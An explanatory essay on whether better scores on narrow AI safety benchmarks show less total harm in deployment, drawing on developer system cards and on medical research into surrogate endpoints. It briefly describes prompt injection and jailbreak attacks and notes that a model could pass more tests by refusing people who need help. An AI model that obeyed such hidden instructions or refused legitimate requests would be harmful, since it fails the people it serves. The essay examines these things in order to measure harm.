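# Whether gains on narrow AI safety benchmarks show less total harm in deployment

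## From a benchmark score to harm in the world

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts or tasks with a scoring rule for measuring how often an AI model behaves unsafely. Companies run these tests on the language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and publish the results when they release a new model, usually in a technical document called a system card. Each test covers one kind of danger, such as abusive text, bad advice to people who may harm themselves, or "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. New models often do better than old ones on several of these tests. Better scores don't by themselves show that people come to less harm, because harm also depends on how many people use the model, what they ask it and what they do with the answers.

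A test item can look quite remote from ordinary use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, discuss one from a test of social bias. A doctor has told a story about two patients, one slim and one obese, and the model must answer which of them has had healthy habits recently. The prompt doesn't give enough information to tell, so the scorer marks a reply that says so as unbiased. Picking the slim patient relies on a stereotype and is marked as biased. The failure rate is the share of responses that the scoring rule counts as unsafe, so 40 biased answers to 1,000 such questions would give a failure rate of 4%. Yu and colleagues point out that real medical questions, unlike this one, come with facts and a clinical setting.

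Developers' own tests are often closer to real use, though they too differ from it on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for a test that the company introduced with earlier models. OpenAI built the test from conversations that represent difficult cases in real use, choosing cases in which its models at the time did not yet give ideal responses. The score is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI runs the test without the live product's additional safeguards and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tests replies to single messages about suicide and self-harm with synthetic prompts, some clearly concerning, some harmless (such as questions about prevention research) and some ambiguous. It leaves out the system prompt, the standing instructions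 that the model receives in the live product.

A narrow gain is a lower failure rate on a test of one danger. One such danger is prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect an AI agent that reads it. In OpenAI's card, the share of these attacks that the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut the failure rate to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. On a set of jailbreak tests for help with hacking, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported fewer failed and borderline responses from Claude Opus 5 than from Opus 4.8 on a test about election integrity, but the newer model's behaviour in longer conversations was otherwise much the same. Some releases improve more broadly. OpenAI says that Astra matched or beat its predecessor across all its safety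 evaluations, though these still measure failure rates on chosen prompts.

### The harm sum

Total deployment harm is all the harm that a system in use causes over a period, summed over every category and weighted by severity. One can write it as

$$H = \sum_c \left( N \times e_c \times f_c \times h_c \times s_c \right) + R + M$$

where *c* runs over the categories of harm. *N* is the volume of use, for example the number of conversations in a month. Exposure, *e*, is how often a given kind of request or situation occurs in live use, here as a share of conversations. The failure rate in live use is *f*. The chance that a failure causes harm is *h*, since a person may ignore bad advice, or may already know what the model should have withheld. Severity, *s*, is the average size of the harm when it does occur, on a scale common to all categories. Any such scale contains a value judgement about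 how many lesser harms equal one grave one.

The last two terms are outside the product. *R* is the harm that refusals cause, such as when a model turns away someone with a legitimate medical question. *M* is the harm from users moving to other systems, since someone refused by a strict model can take the same request to a laxer one. *M* may be negative if a change draws people away from a more dangerous system.

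A benchmark estimates *f* for one category. It does not measure volume, exposure, or what happens after a bad reply reaches a person. OpenAI and Anthropic also test how often their models refuse harmless requests, which bears on *R*, but these tests do not measure what people lose when they are needlessly refused. Yu and colleagues use a shorter version of the same product, multiplying failure rate, prevalence and severity, and observe that current safety benchmarks report only the failure rate.

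Yu and colleagues' worked example uses money as a stand-in for harm. On HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, has a failure rate of about 0.6% on requests for copyrighted material inside known jailbreak prompts. Roughly 1% of queries in a public collection of about a million real chatbot queries follow a jailbreak pattern. Yu and colleagues estimate the chance that an infringement ends in a lawsuit or payment at about 0.2%, by comparing about 3,900 new federal copyright cases a year with about two million takedown notices. They then assume a typical court award of $31,591 and a platform with 1,000 daily users who send ten queries each, or 3.65 million queries a year. Multiplying these factors, each rounded to a power or half-power of ten, gives about $10,000 a year. With the same model, a platform with a million daily users would face about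 $10 million a year.

Yu and colleagues say that most of these inputs are guesses. The 1% covers all jailbreaks, most of which probably have nothing to do with copyright, and it leaves out people who ask for a paywalled article without using a jailbreak. The severity figure is even less certain. The $31,591 is the midpoint of past awards on a logarithmic scale, and awards two standard deviations above it reach about $2.9 million. If awards follow a lognormal curve with that spread, the average award is about 13 times the midpoint, and using the average would by itself raise the estimate above $100,000. The failure rate is probably the best-measured input, and measuring it more precisely would do little to narrow the estimate.

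### A small category and a growing user base

Suppose that bad advice on self-harm accounts for 10% of all the harm a chatbot causes. This share is invented, and a benchmark could not supply the real one. If total harm is 100 units, the category contributes 10. If a new model halves the failure rate in this category and nothing else changes, the category contributes 5 units and total harm falls by 5%, to 95. In general, the proportional fall in total harm is the category's share multiplied by the proportional fall in its failure rate. Even a model that never failed in this category would remove at most 10% of the harm, and a rise of about 5.6% in the other 90 units would cancel the benefit of the halving.

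The phrase "if nothing else changes" covers three assumptions. The failure rate in live use has to halve along with the rate on the test. The model must not achieve this by refusing people it used to help. And the remaining failures must be no worse, on average, than those that went away, which a pass-or-fail score cannot show. Suppose a tenth of the failures cause 80% of the harm in the category, and the new model removes half of all failures, all from the milder nine tenths. Halving the failure rate then cuts the category's harm by only 11%, and total harm by about 1%.

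Growth in use can outweigh a much broader safety improvement. If the failure rate falls by 30% in every category while use of the product grows by 50%, total harm rises by 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05), leaving aside refusals and movement between systems. With that much growth, failure rates have to fall by a third to keep total harm constant. If the only improvement is the halving in the self-harm category, total harm rises by 42.5% (0.95 × 1.5 = 1.425).

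Growth of 50% is realistic. On 6 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, as Willison (2025) recorded in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. By 29 September 2026 the company's figure was 1.2 billion, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). The pace was uneven, and Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI* that the last 200 million had arrived in two months. Growth at that rate would cancel a cut of one sixth in every failure rate over the same two months. These are OpenAI's own counts, and they measure people, whereas the harm sum needs the number of conversations or tasks. That number may have grown faster than the number of users, since CTV News quotes the company as saying that people use its models "more deeply"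 as they gain confidence.

Harm per use is total harm divided by the volume of use. In the volume example, harm per use falls by 30% while total harm rises by 5%, for the same product over the same period. Someone choosing between two models for a given task needs the figure per use, while a health service that treats the people harmed needs the total.

Safety work can still have prevented harm when the total rises. With 50% more use and no improvement, harm would have reached 1.5 times its old level, but the lower failure rates held it to 1.05 times. This comparison assumes that use would have grown as much without the safety gains. Some of the growth may have come from those gains, for example if a school lets its pupils use the product because of its better safety record. The new users may also have switched from a chatbot with a higher failure rate, in which case harm across all systems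 could fall while harm from this one rises.

### Three claims about a score

A benchmark score is what medical statisticians call a surrogate, a measure used in place of the outcome that matters (the target outcome) because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. Doctors, for example, use blood cholesterol in place of deaths from heart disease. Here the target outcome is total deployment harm. A developer who offers a better score as evidence of less harm relies on three claims, and people easily take evidence for one as evidence for the others.

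The most modest claim is that the score is accurate, meaning that the model breaks the scoring rule as often as the score implies on prompts like those in the test. Evidence for this comes from repeated runs, larger sets of prompts and checks on the scorer. The scorer is often an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs, and researchers check it against human reviewers. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that their judge gave exactly the same label as an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items. The two differed mainly where the expert inferred a meaning beyond the message's explicit wording, and such differences are serious in conversations about suicide. Even perfect agreement would not show that the scoring rule is the right one to use. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi complains that OpenAI's tests on mental health and self-harm register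 only whether a reply broke the company's policy, when it matters more whether the reply helped or harmed the user.

A stronger claim is that a model with a lower failure rate on the test also has a lower failure rate in production traffic. This can be false even when the score is accurate, because the test prompts differ from what people send or the live product wraps the model in filters and instructions that the test leaves out. The evidence has to come from real use, either from samples of live conversations or from deployment simulation, in which a developer has the new model regenerate the next reply in past conversations before release. OpenAI's card describes a related exercise on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as its predecessor. That result covers only one kind of traffic, and it is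 a count of failures rather than a measure of harm.

A higher benchmark score is evidence of less total harm in deployment only if changes in the score predict changes in harm. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, makes the corresponding point about commercial products. A company deciding whether to release a change needs to know whether the change's effect on the score predicts its effect on users. The usual ways of validating a test don't establish this. They show that the judge agrees with people about single outputs, or that the test ranks whole models as people would. In Schultzberg's running example, a judge scores whether each reply from an automated support agent resolves the customer's ticket correctly under company policy. The company wants the problem to stay solved, with no hand-off to a human and no further contact within seven days. Even if the judge is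 right about every reply, a new version of the agent could raise the score without reducing the number of customers who come back.

Evidence for this kind of prediction consists of pairs, each made up of a change in the score and a change in the outcome, from many past changes to a system. A single release provides only one pair, and Schultzberg notes that one pair is not enough to tell a stable relationship from the peculiarities of that change. The outcomes in Schultzberg's paper are ones a company already records, such as engagement, revenue and resolved tickets. Harm is harder to record because much of it happens after the conversation has ended and out of the developer's sight. Trials that follow people can measure harm directly, but they cover only a few kinds of harm and a few versions of a model.

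## How medicine tests whether a substitute measure can be trusted

Randomised trials, which assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison, often record both a surrogate and the outcome that patients care about. Each such trial gives a pair of results, the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. Medicine has many of these pairs, which a single model release cannot supply. Statisticians have learned to ask for them partly because some plausible surrogates failed badly, the best-known case being a trial of heart drugs in the late 1980s.

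### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who survive a heart attack often have early, extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Many patients don't notice these beats, but *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) cites a fourfold higher death rate among patients with more than ten an hour. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's public registration, 8 to 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within the next year. About half of those deaths were sudden, presumably from a disturbed heart rhythm. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and doctors often prescribed them in the hope of preventing such deaths. Earlier trials of these drugs had found no gain in survival, but most were small and did not select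 patients with frequent extra beats, so they did not settle whether suppressing the beats could save lives.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute first ran a pilot study with 500 patients. Three of the drugs tested, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats, and in 1987 the institute began the full trial at 27 centres. Patients had to have at least six extra beats an hour and a heart that pumped less strongly than normal. The investigators first gave them the drugs openly to find out who responded. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* reports that only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80%, and whose short runs of rapid beats fell by at least 90%, were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which they received. The drugs had therefore worked on the surrogate in everyone who entered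 the comparison.

By 30 March 1989 the investigators had recruited 2,309 patients, of whom 1,727 had responded and entered the randomised part. Their *Preliminary Report* (1989) shows that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance) of 1.6 to 4.5. There were 33 deaths from arrhythmia or non-fatal cardiac arrests, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators also counted deaths from every cause. This precaution matters in cancer screening too, where fewer deaths from one cancer may not mean fewer deaths overall.

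The result surprised the trial's safety board, according to *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989). The planners had at first chosen a one-sided statistical test, which allows for a benefit or no effect but not for harm. *Deadly Medicines and Organised Crime* (Gøtzsche, Smith and Rennie, 2019) attributes this choice to cardiologists who could not imagine that the treatments might be harmful. More than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when the result became public. The trial's death rates don't apply to all of them, since many took the drugs for rhythm problems other than those the trial studied.

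Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were equally common in both groups, so counting those events would not have revealed the danger. The investigators continued testing moricizine alone, but stopped that trial early too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, against 3 of 660 in the comparison group. If encainide and flecainide also caused some of their harm in the first days, the earlier comparison understated it, because patients who died while the investigators were still looking for responders never entered the randomised phase.

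### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions that a surrogate must meet. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* (Belin, Tan and colleagues, 2020) lists four. Here, *Z* is the treatment a patient receives, *S* is the surrogate, *T* is the target outcome, and P(T | S) is the probability of each outcome among patients with a given value of the surrogate.

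- The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
- The treatment affects the target outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
- The surrogate and the target outcome are associated: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
- The surrogate captures the treatment's full effect on the target outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Full capture, the demanding condition, means that once a doctor knows how many extra beats a patient has, learning whether the patient takes the drug or the placebo adds nothing to the prediction of death. In *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) state a version of this condition for medical surrogates that an AI model computes from scans or heart tracings. They stress that it is much stronger than a close association between surrogate and outcome, because the surrogate has to reflect how the treatment works.

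If full capture holds, the effect on the surrogate determines the effect on the outcome. Let *S* = 1 mean frequent extra beats and *T* = 1 mean death, with *Z* = 1 for the drug and *Z* = 0 for the placebo. Then

$$P(T{=}1 \mid Z{=}1) - P(T{=}1 \mid Z{=}0) = \big[P(T{=}1 \mid S{=}1) - P(T{=}1 \mid S{=}0)\big] \times \big[P(S{=}1 \mid Z{=}1) - P(S{=}1 \mid Z{=}0)\big]$$

The left side is the drug's effect on the risk of death. On the right, the difference in deaths between patients with frequent and with few extra beats is positive, and the drug's effect on extra beats is negative. Their product is negative, so the drug must lower the risk of death. Encainide and flecainide raised it, so full capture cannot have held for them.

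Researchers find these criteria hard to use. Full capture requires that no difference in the target outcome remain between treatment groups after accounting for the surrogate, but a trial may find no difference because it had too few patients to detect one. Showing that the treatment affects the target outcome requires the long, large trial that the surrogate was meant to replace. Even a large trial tests only one treatment against one comparison, so a surrogate that meets the criteria may still fail for the next drug.

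### How a better surrogate can come with more deaths

Statisticians call the pattern in the heart trial the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, yet the treatment does harm. A hypothetical trial with 1,000 patients in each group shows how this can happen.

| Deaths | Frequent extra beats | Few extra beats | All patients |
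|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 32 of 800 (4%) | 2 of 200 (1%) | 34 of 1,000 |
| Drug | 7 of 100 (7%) | 36 of 900 (4%) | 43 of 1,000 |
| Both groups | 39 of 900 (4.3%) | 38 of 1,100 (3.5%) | 77 of 2,000 |

The drug cuts the share of patients with frequent extra beats from 80% to 10%. If it did nothing else, 13 patients would die instead of 34 (4% of the 100 with frequent beats plus 1% of the 900 without). But it also causes a fatal heart rhythm in 3 of every 100 people who take it, regardless of how often they have extra beats. This adds 30 deaths, for a total of 43, nine more than on placebo. Patients with frequent beats still die at a higher rate than those without, whether on placebo, on the drug, or in both groups combined. A doctor could therefore use frequent beats to identify the patients in most danger, but not to decide whether to prescribe the drug.

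The harm in this example occurs through a route that the surrogate doesn't capture. Something similar probably happened in the real trial. Such drugs can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal fast rhythm, as Maloney explained, or make the heart more prone to a fatal quivering when it is short of blood. He added that the trial's data did not clearly establish the cause of the extra deaths, and the investigators still called the mechanism unknown in their final analysis. An AI model could similarly do harm if it passed more safety tests by refusing more people who needed help.

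The paradox can also arise when the surrogate and the outcome share a cause. A heart attack leaves scars, and scarred muscle may produce both the extra beats and the fatal rhythms. If so, a drug that suppresses the extra beats leaves the scars in place, and patients get its side effects with no benefit. Training a model on prompts that resemble a safety test carries a similar risk, because the score may rise while the weakness it used to reflect remains.

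A better average can also hide harm to some patients. Suppose a drug reduces extra heartbeats in 900 people with sturdy hearts and lowers their risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, which saves about one life. In 100 people with fragile hearts, it adds extra beats and raises the risk of death by five percentage points, which causes about five more deaths. The average number of extra beats falls across the whole group, even though about four more people die overall. The self-harm test in the previous section came close to this, since the milder failures went away while the grave ones stayed the same.

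Surrogates can also understate a drug's benefit. Beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, improved survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra heartbeats, so anyone who judged them by extra heartbeats alone would have underrated them.

### From patients to trials

Individual-level association, the link between surrogate and outcome across patients, is useful for prognosis. A regulator deciding on a drug needs trial-level association, which is how well, across many trials, a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues set out a method in 2000 for measuring both, ideally from the records of every patient in every trial. Belin and colleagues describe it as the recommended approach.

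The trial-level part has two stages. For each trial *i*, the researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, α, and its effect on the target outcome, β. They then fit a line through all the pairs:

$$\beta_i = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \alpha_i + \varepsilon_i \qquad\qquad R^2_{\text{trial}} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_i)}{\operatorname{Var}(\beta_i)}$$

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line accounts for. At 1, the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome exactly, and at 0 it doesn't help predict it. The intercept γ₀ is the average effect a treatment has on the outcome when it leaves the surrogate unchanged. An intercept far from zero suggests that treatments of this kind often help or harm in ways that don't involve the surrogate.

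Trials estimate α and β with error. A common shortcut gives larger trials more weight but otherwise ignores this error, while the fuller method adjusts for it. The adjustment matters because both estimates come from the same patients. If healthier patients end up in the treatment group by chance, both effects look better than they are, and the link between them can look stronger than it is.

Statisticians calculate the surrogate threshold effect to tell regulators how large an improvement in the surrogate has to be, which R² does not measure. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which they can predict a beneficial effect on the target outcome at a stated confidence, usually 95%. They draw a prediction band around the fitted line, wide enough that it should contain the outcome effect of a new trial, and find the point where the whole band first lies on the side of benefit. With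 few trials or a loose fit the band is wide, so a new treatment needs a larger effect on the surrogate before they can predict a benefit.

### A strong link, a weak one and a doubtful one

Cancer researchers have done many of these validations, because survival takes years to observe. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials* (Mauguen, Pignon and colleagues, 2013) used the records of 15,071 lung cancer patients from 60 randomised trials. Seventeen of the trials compared surgery followed by chemotherapy with surgery alone. The surrogate was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. In these trials, its squared correlation with overall survival was 0.83 at the individual level, and the trial-level R² was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.95). When Mauguen and colleagues left out each of the 17 trials in turn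 and predicted its effect on survival from the others, every observed effect fell inside its 95% prediction interval.

The surrogate threshold effect in these trials was a hazard ratio of 0.88. A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups, so 0.88 means relapses and deaths occur at a 12% lower rate with treatment. To predict a survival benefit, a new trial's whole confidence interval has to lie below 0.88. A hazard ratio of 0.75 with an interval from 0.66 to 0.85 would qualify, but one of 0.80 with an interval from 0.70 to 0.91 would not, although it is good evidence that the treatment delays relapse.

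The link is much weaker in follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing cancer of the immune system. *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms* (Simon, Al-Sawaf and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of 22 trials with 10,729 patients, in which progression-free survival, the time until the disease worsens or the patient dies, had a trial-level R² of 0.15 with overall survival. One likely reason is that patients whose disease returns go on to other treatments, which often work, so delaying a relapse does less to delay death. Few patients die during a trial, which also makes effects on survival hard to measure.

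In the same disease, complete remission at 30 months predicts progression-free survival well, with an R² of 0.88 across 13 trials. But progression-free survival is itself a surrogate, and its link to overall survival is weak. Similarly, if a developer showed that test scores predict the failure rate in production traffic, someone would still need to show how that failure rate relates to harm.

Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a slow-growing blood cancer, falls in between. In *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia*, Simon, Ligtvoet and colleagues (2024) compared progression-free survival with overall survival and reported patient-level correlations above 0.9. Part of that correlation comes from how the measures are defined, because 370 of the 1,211 patients who died in their own trials had no recorded progression, which makes their two survival times identical. The correlation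 between treatment effects was lower, at 0.75 (R² = 0.56).

Researchers disagree on whether a correlation of 0.75 is good enough. IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefit of medicines, treats a trial-level correlation of 0.7 or less as weak evidence for a surrogate, 0.85 or more (an R² of at least 0.72) as strong, and anything between as moderate. On this scale the lung cancer surrogate is strong, the leukaemia one moderate and the follicular lymphoma one weak. The leukaemia result would also count as "good" under the standard Mauguen and colleagues use, an R² above 0.5, but it would fall short of the 0.6 that Belin and colleagues require. There is no international consensus, and Simon, Al-Sawaf and colleagues describe the thresholds as arbitrary.

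The uncertainty around an estimate matters more than the choice between these scales. Simon, Ligtvoet and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.76 for the leukaemia correlation. The usual formula gives an interval of that width if each of the 8,065 patients counts as an independent observation, but the correlation comes from only 21 treatment comparisons. With 21 observations, the same formula gives about 0.47 to 0.89, which extends from IQWiG's weak band into its strong one.

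Researchers also accept surrogates on much less evidence. Belin and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in cancer. In 47, the researchers concluded that the surrogate was valid, but in 15 of those they gave no quantitative support. Mistakes of this kind affect patients' treatment. In 2008 the US drug regulator, the FDA, gave early approval to bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer because it delayed progression. The agency withdrew the approval in 2011, after further trials showed a smaller delay and no gain in survival.

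### What agencies ask for, and what waiting costs

*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) describes how agencies that advise health systems on which treatments to pay for sort the evidence for a surrogate into three levels. The lowest (level 3) is biological plausibility, meaning that the surrogate lies on the path from disease to outcome. The next (level 2) is individual-level association, and the highest (level 1) is trial-level association from randomised trials. Before the heart trial, extra beats had only the two lower levels of support. In Germany, a company may present results on an unvalidated surrogate, but the authorities accept them as proof of added benefit only if the surrogate threshold effect supports them.

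The case for a safety benchmark usually starts with plausibility. Bad advice on self-harm can injure someone, so a test of that advice measures something on the path to harm. Individual-level evidence would show that people who receive the replies marked as failures come to more harm than people who receive the others. Neither plausibility nor individual-level evidence would show that a new model with a better score causes less harm.

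Taylor and colleagues also argue for surrogates, using kidney disease as their main example. Kidney failure may take 10 to 20 years to develop, so trials in early disease, when treatment might do most good, cannot feasibly wait for it. The surrogate is the yearly loss of filtration rate, a measure of how fast the kidneys clean the blood. Across 66 randomised trials, treatment effects on this loss over three years predicted effects on serious kidney outcomes with an R² of 0.97 (0.82 to 1.00). Slowing the loss by a further 0.75 millilitres a minute per year, adjusted for body size, is associated with a 23% lower hazard of those outcomes. The 23% follows from the fitted line's slope of −0.35 on the logarithm of the hazard ratio, since exp(−0.35 × 0.75) is about 0.77.

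How well even this surrogate performs depends on how researchers measure it. Many kidney treatments cause an immediate change in filtration that differs from their long-run effect. If researchers leave out that early phase, R² drops to 0.55. The target outcome also overlaps with the surrogate, because it counts very low filtration and a doubling of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, along with dialysis and transplants. With a stricter outcome that left out the creatinine criterion, R² was 0.92 for the three-year measure and 0.87 for the long-run one. Several of the review's authors report receiving money from drug companies, but regulators in the United States and Europe have also accepted the measure.

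Waiting for data on the target outcome can also harm patients. Regulators approved several of the early antiviral drugs for AIDS because they raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the disease destroys. Waiting for survival data would have kept the drugs from people who were already dying. American and European regulators now base over half of their drug approvals on surrogates. Trials that measure the target outcome can also give the wrong answer. A trial of a kidney drug, for example, can miss a real benefit if it is too short or enrols people unlikely to reach kidney failure before it ends.

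Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, warn that trials with surrogate outcomes tend to be small and short and so give little information on harms. They advise researchers to record the target outcome even when a trial is too small to show a clear effect on it, because those records can reveal harm and help to validate the surrogate later. Doctors were already prescribing encainide and flecainide widely because of the drugs' effect on heart rhythm, and researchers discovered the excess deaths because they counted deaths in a large trial.

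A validation also covers only the treatments and patients it came from. LDL cholesterol predicts the effect of statins on deaths from heart disease, but Taylor and colleagues note that it seems to predict less well for fibrates, another class of drug that lowers blood fats. Mauguen and colleagues warn that their lung cancer result, which came from chemotherapy and radiotherapy, may not hold for drugs that target particular molecules. In leukaemia, even the link between the substitute measure and the outcome in individual patients varied with the treatment. Simon, Ligtvoet and colleagues put it at 0.52 for patients on chemotherapy, with or without antibodies, and 0.91 for patients on targeted drugs, where 1 is perfect agreement.

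A new drug has no outcome data yet, so researchers must rely on earlier trials of similar drugs. Taylor and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg problem". If the new drug belongs to another class, or the patients have a different disease, the earlier trials may no longer count as level 1 evidence. Anyone who validates a safety benchmark must likewise judge which changes to a model are alike. A prompt filter and a new round of training can raise a score by the same amount in different ways, and the link between score and harm may hold for only one of them. A link found among adults at work may also not hold for teenagers who talk to a chatbot at night.

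## Testing whether evaluation gains predict outcomes across past model changes

Companies that run online products often test changes on live users, so they can collect the pairs of effects that medicine gets from clinical trials. Schultzberg, a researcher at the music-streaming company Spotify, works out how they could use such pairs to judge an evaluation of a product built on a language model. Each past change to the system, such as a reworded prompt, a new way of retrieving documents or a different model, counts as one trial. The first effect in each pair is on the offline evaluation, which scores the system's output on a set of test tasks. The second is on the live outcome, which the company measures in an A/B test that randomly gives users one of two versions of the product.

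### Four kinds of validity

When people call an evaluation valid, they may mean any of four things.

| Kind of validity | What it means | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level | The judge labels each reply as a person would | Agreement between the judge and human reviewers |
| Cross-system | The evaluation ranks different models as an outside measure does | Benchmark scores compared with people's preferences |
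| Unit-level | Within one experiment, the score accounts for a change's whole effect on each user's outcome | Scores and outcomes for the same users |
| Trial-level | A change's effect on the score predicts its effect on the outcome | Pairs of effects from many past changes |

A company that wants to release a change based on its evaluation score alone needs trial-level validity. Unit-level validity, which is Prentice's condition of full capture, usually can't be checked with an offline evaluation, because the evaluation scores replies to test tasks while the outcome comes from users who never saw those replies.

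Schultzberg proves that full capture can hold in every experiment while the score predicts nothing about the next change. In his example, every change raises the score, half by one point and half by two. Independently, half the changes raise the outcome by one unit and half lower it by one unit. Within each experiment, the change affects users only through the score, as Prentice requires. But the effect of a point on the outcome varies between experiments and can be positive or negative. Knowing that a new change raised the score by two points therefore gives only an even chance of guessing whether users are better off. Conversely, a score can be too noisy to capture any one user's outcome, yet a change's average effect on the score can match its average effect on the outcome every time.

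### How noise hides a real relationship

A company never sees the true effects. The evaluation has a limited number of tasks and the A/B test a limited number of users, so both estimates contain error, which makes the relationship look weaker than it is. If Ω is the variance of the true effects across changes and V is the average variance of the error, for the score (S) and the outcome (Y), then

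$$R^2_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\Omega_S}{\Omega_S + V_S} \times \frac{\Omega_Y}{\Omega_Y + V_Y} \times R^2_{\text{true}}$$

Schultzberg illustrates this with invented figures for his automated support agent, with solved tickets as the outcome. True effects on the score have a variance of 4 and the error has a variance of 1, so the first fraction is 0.8. True effects on the outcome and the error in measuring them each have a variance of 0.09, so the second is 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 therefore appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A company that looked only at the raw correlation might discard a useful evaluation.

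The company can correct for this by subtracting the error variances, which it can estimate from the size of its tests. In the example, the observed variances are 5 and 0.18, and the squared covariance between the two effects is 0.216. Dividing 0.216 by 5 × 0.18 gives 0.24. Subtracting the error leaves variances of 4 and 0.09, and dividing 0.216 by 4 × 0.09 recovers 0.6.

This correction works only if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. They are related if the company scores the same live conversations that it uses to measure the outcome, just as in trials that measure both effects on the same patients. With a correlation of 0.3 between the errors, the corrected estimate in Schultzberg's simulations averages 0.86 when the true value is 0.6. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in experiments on online platforms. Analysts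 randomly reshuffle users between the two groups so that no real effects remain, yet they still find a strong relationship when they plot the effects on two related metrics across many of these sham experiments.

Even when the errors in the two measures are unrelated, the corrected R² can be far from the true value. Schultzberg simulated histories of 200 changes with a true R² of 0.5. When the error in both measures was as large as the real variation, the uncorrected estimate averaged about 0.13 and the corrected one about 0.53, but the corrected estimate was typically off by about 0.17 in any one run. When the error was twice as large as the real variation, it was typically off by 0.28.

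### When to release, test or stop

The corrected variances also give a rule for new changes. Schultzberg assumes that the true effects follow a bivariate normal distribution, which means among other things that the outcome effect rises in a straight line with the score effect. In his example the average past change raised the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05 points. For a new change with a measured gain of *x* points on the score, the predicted effect on the outcome is

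$$m(x) = \mu_Y + \frac{\Omega_{SY}}{\Omega_S + \sigma_S^2}(x - \mu_S) = 0.05 + 0.093\,(x - 0.5)$$

where μ is the average effect of past changes, Ω_SY the covariance between the two true effects, and σ_S² the error variance of the new evaluation. The real effect scatters around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. At *x* = 2.94 the prediction is a gain of 0.28 points, about 1.28 standard deviations above zero, which leaves a 10% chance that the change does nothing for users or makes things worse. The company releases any change that gains at least 2.94 points, since the risk is smaller the larger the gain. This is the surrogate threshold effect again, applied to software. If the score falls by at least 3.02 points, the chance that the change helps is 10% or less, and the company stops it. Everything in between goes to an A/B test.

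The rule settles only about a fifth of cases, releasing 14% of changes and stopping 6%. It settles fewer when the relationship is weaker. The release threshold rises to 4.84 points at a true R² of 0.3 and falls to 1.85 points at 0.9. The threshold also rises when the evaluation is noisier, reaching 5.18 points if the standard error doubles from one point to two.

A real company would have to estimate all these quantities. Schultzberg simulated companies that aimed to keep the share of mistaken releases below 5%. When they had 100 past changes to learn from, 20% of the companies chose a rule that missed this target, and with 400 changes 6% did. A hidden mixture of different kinds of changes is a bigger problem. If one change in five comes from a group where the score is a poor predictor of the outcome, the estimated R² for the whole collection is still nearly right (0.34 against a true 0.33),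 but 26% of releases fail to help under a rule meant to limit that share to 10%.

The rule also limits only the chance that a change makes things worse, regardless of how much worse. Two changes with the same 10% chance of making things worse count as equally safe, even if one might result in a few fewer solved tickets and the other might cause a serious injury. A version for safety would have to account for how bad the mistakes could be.

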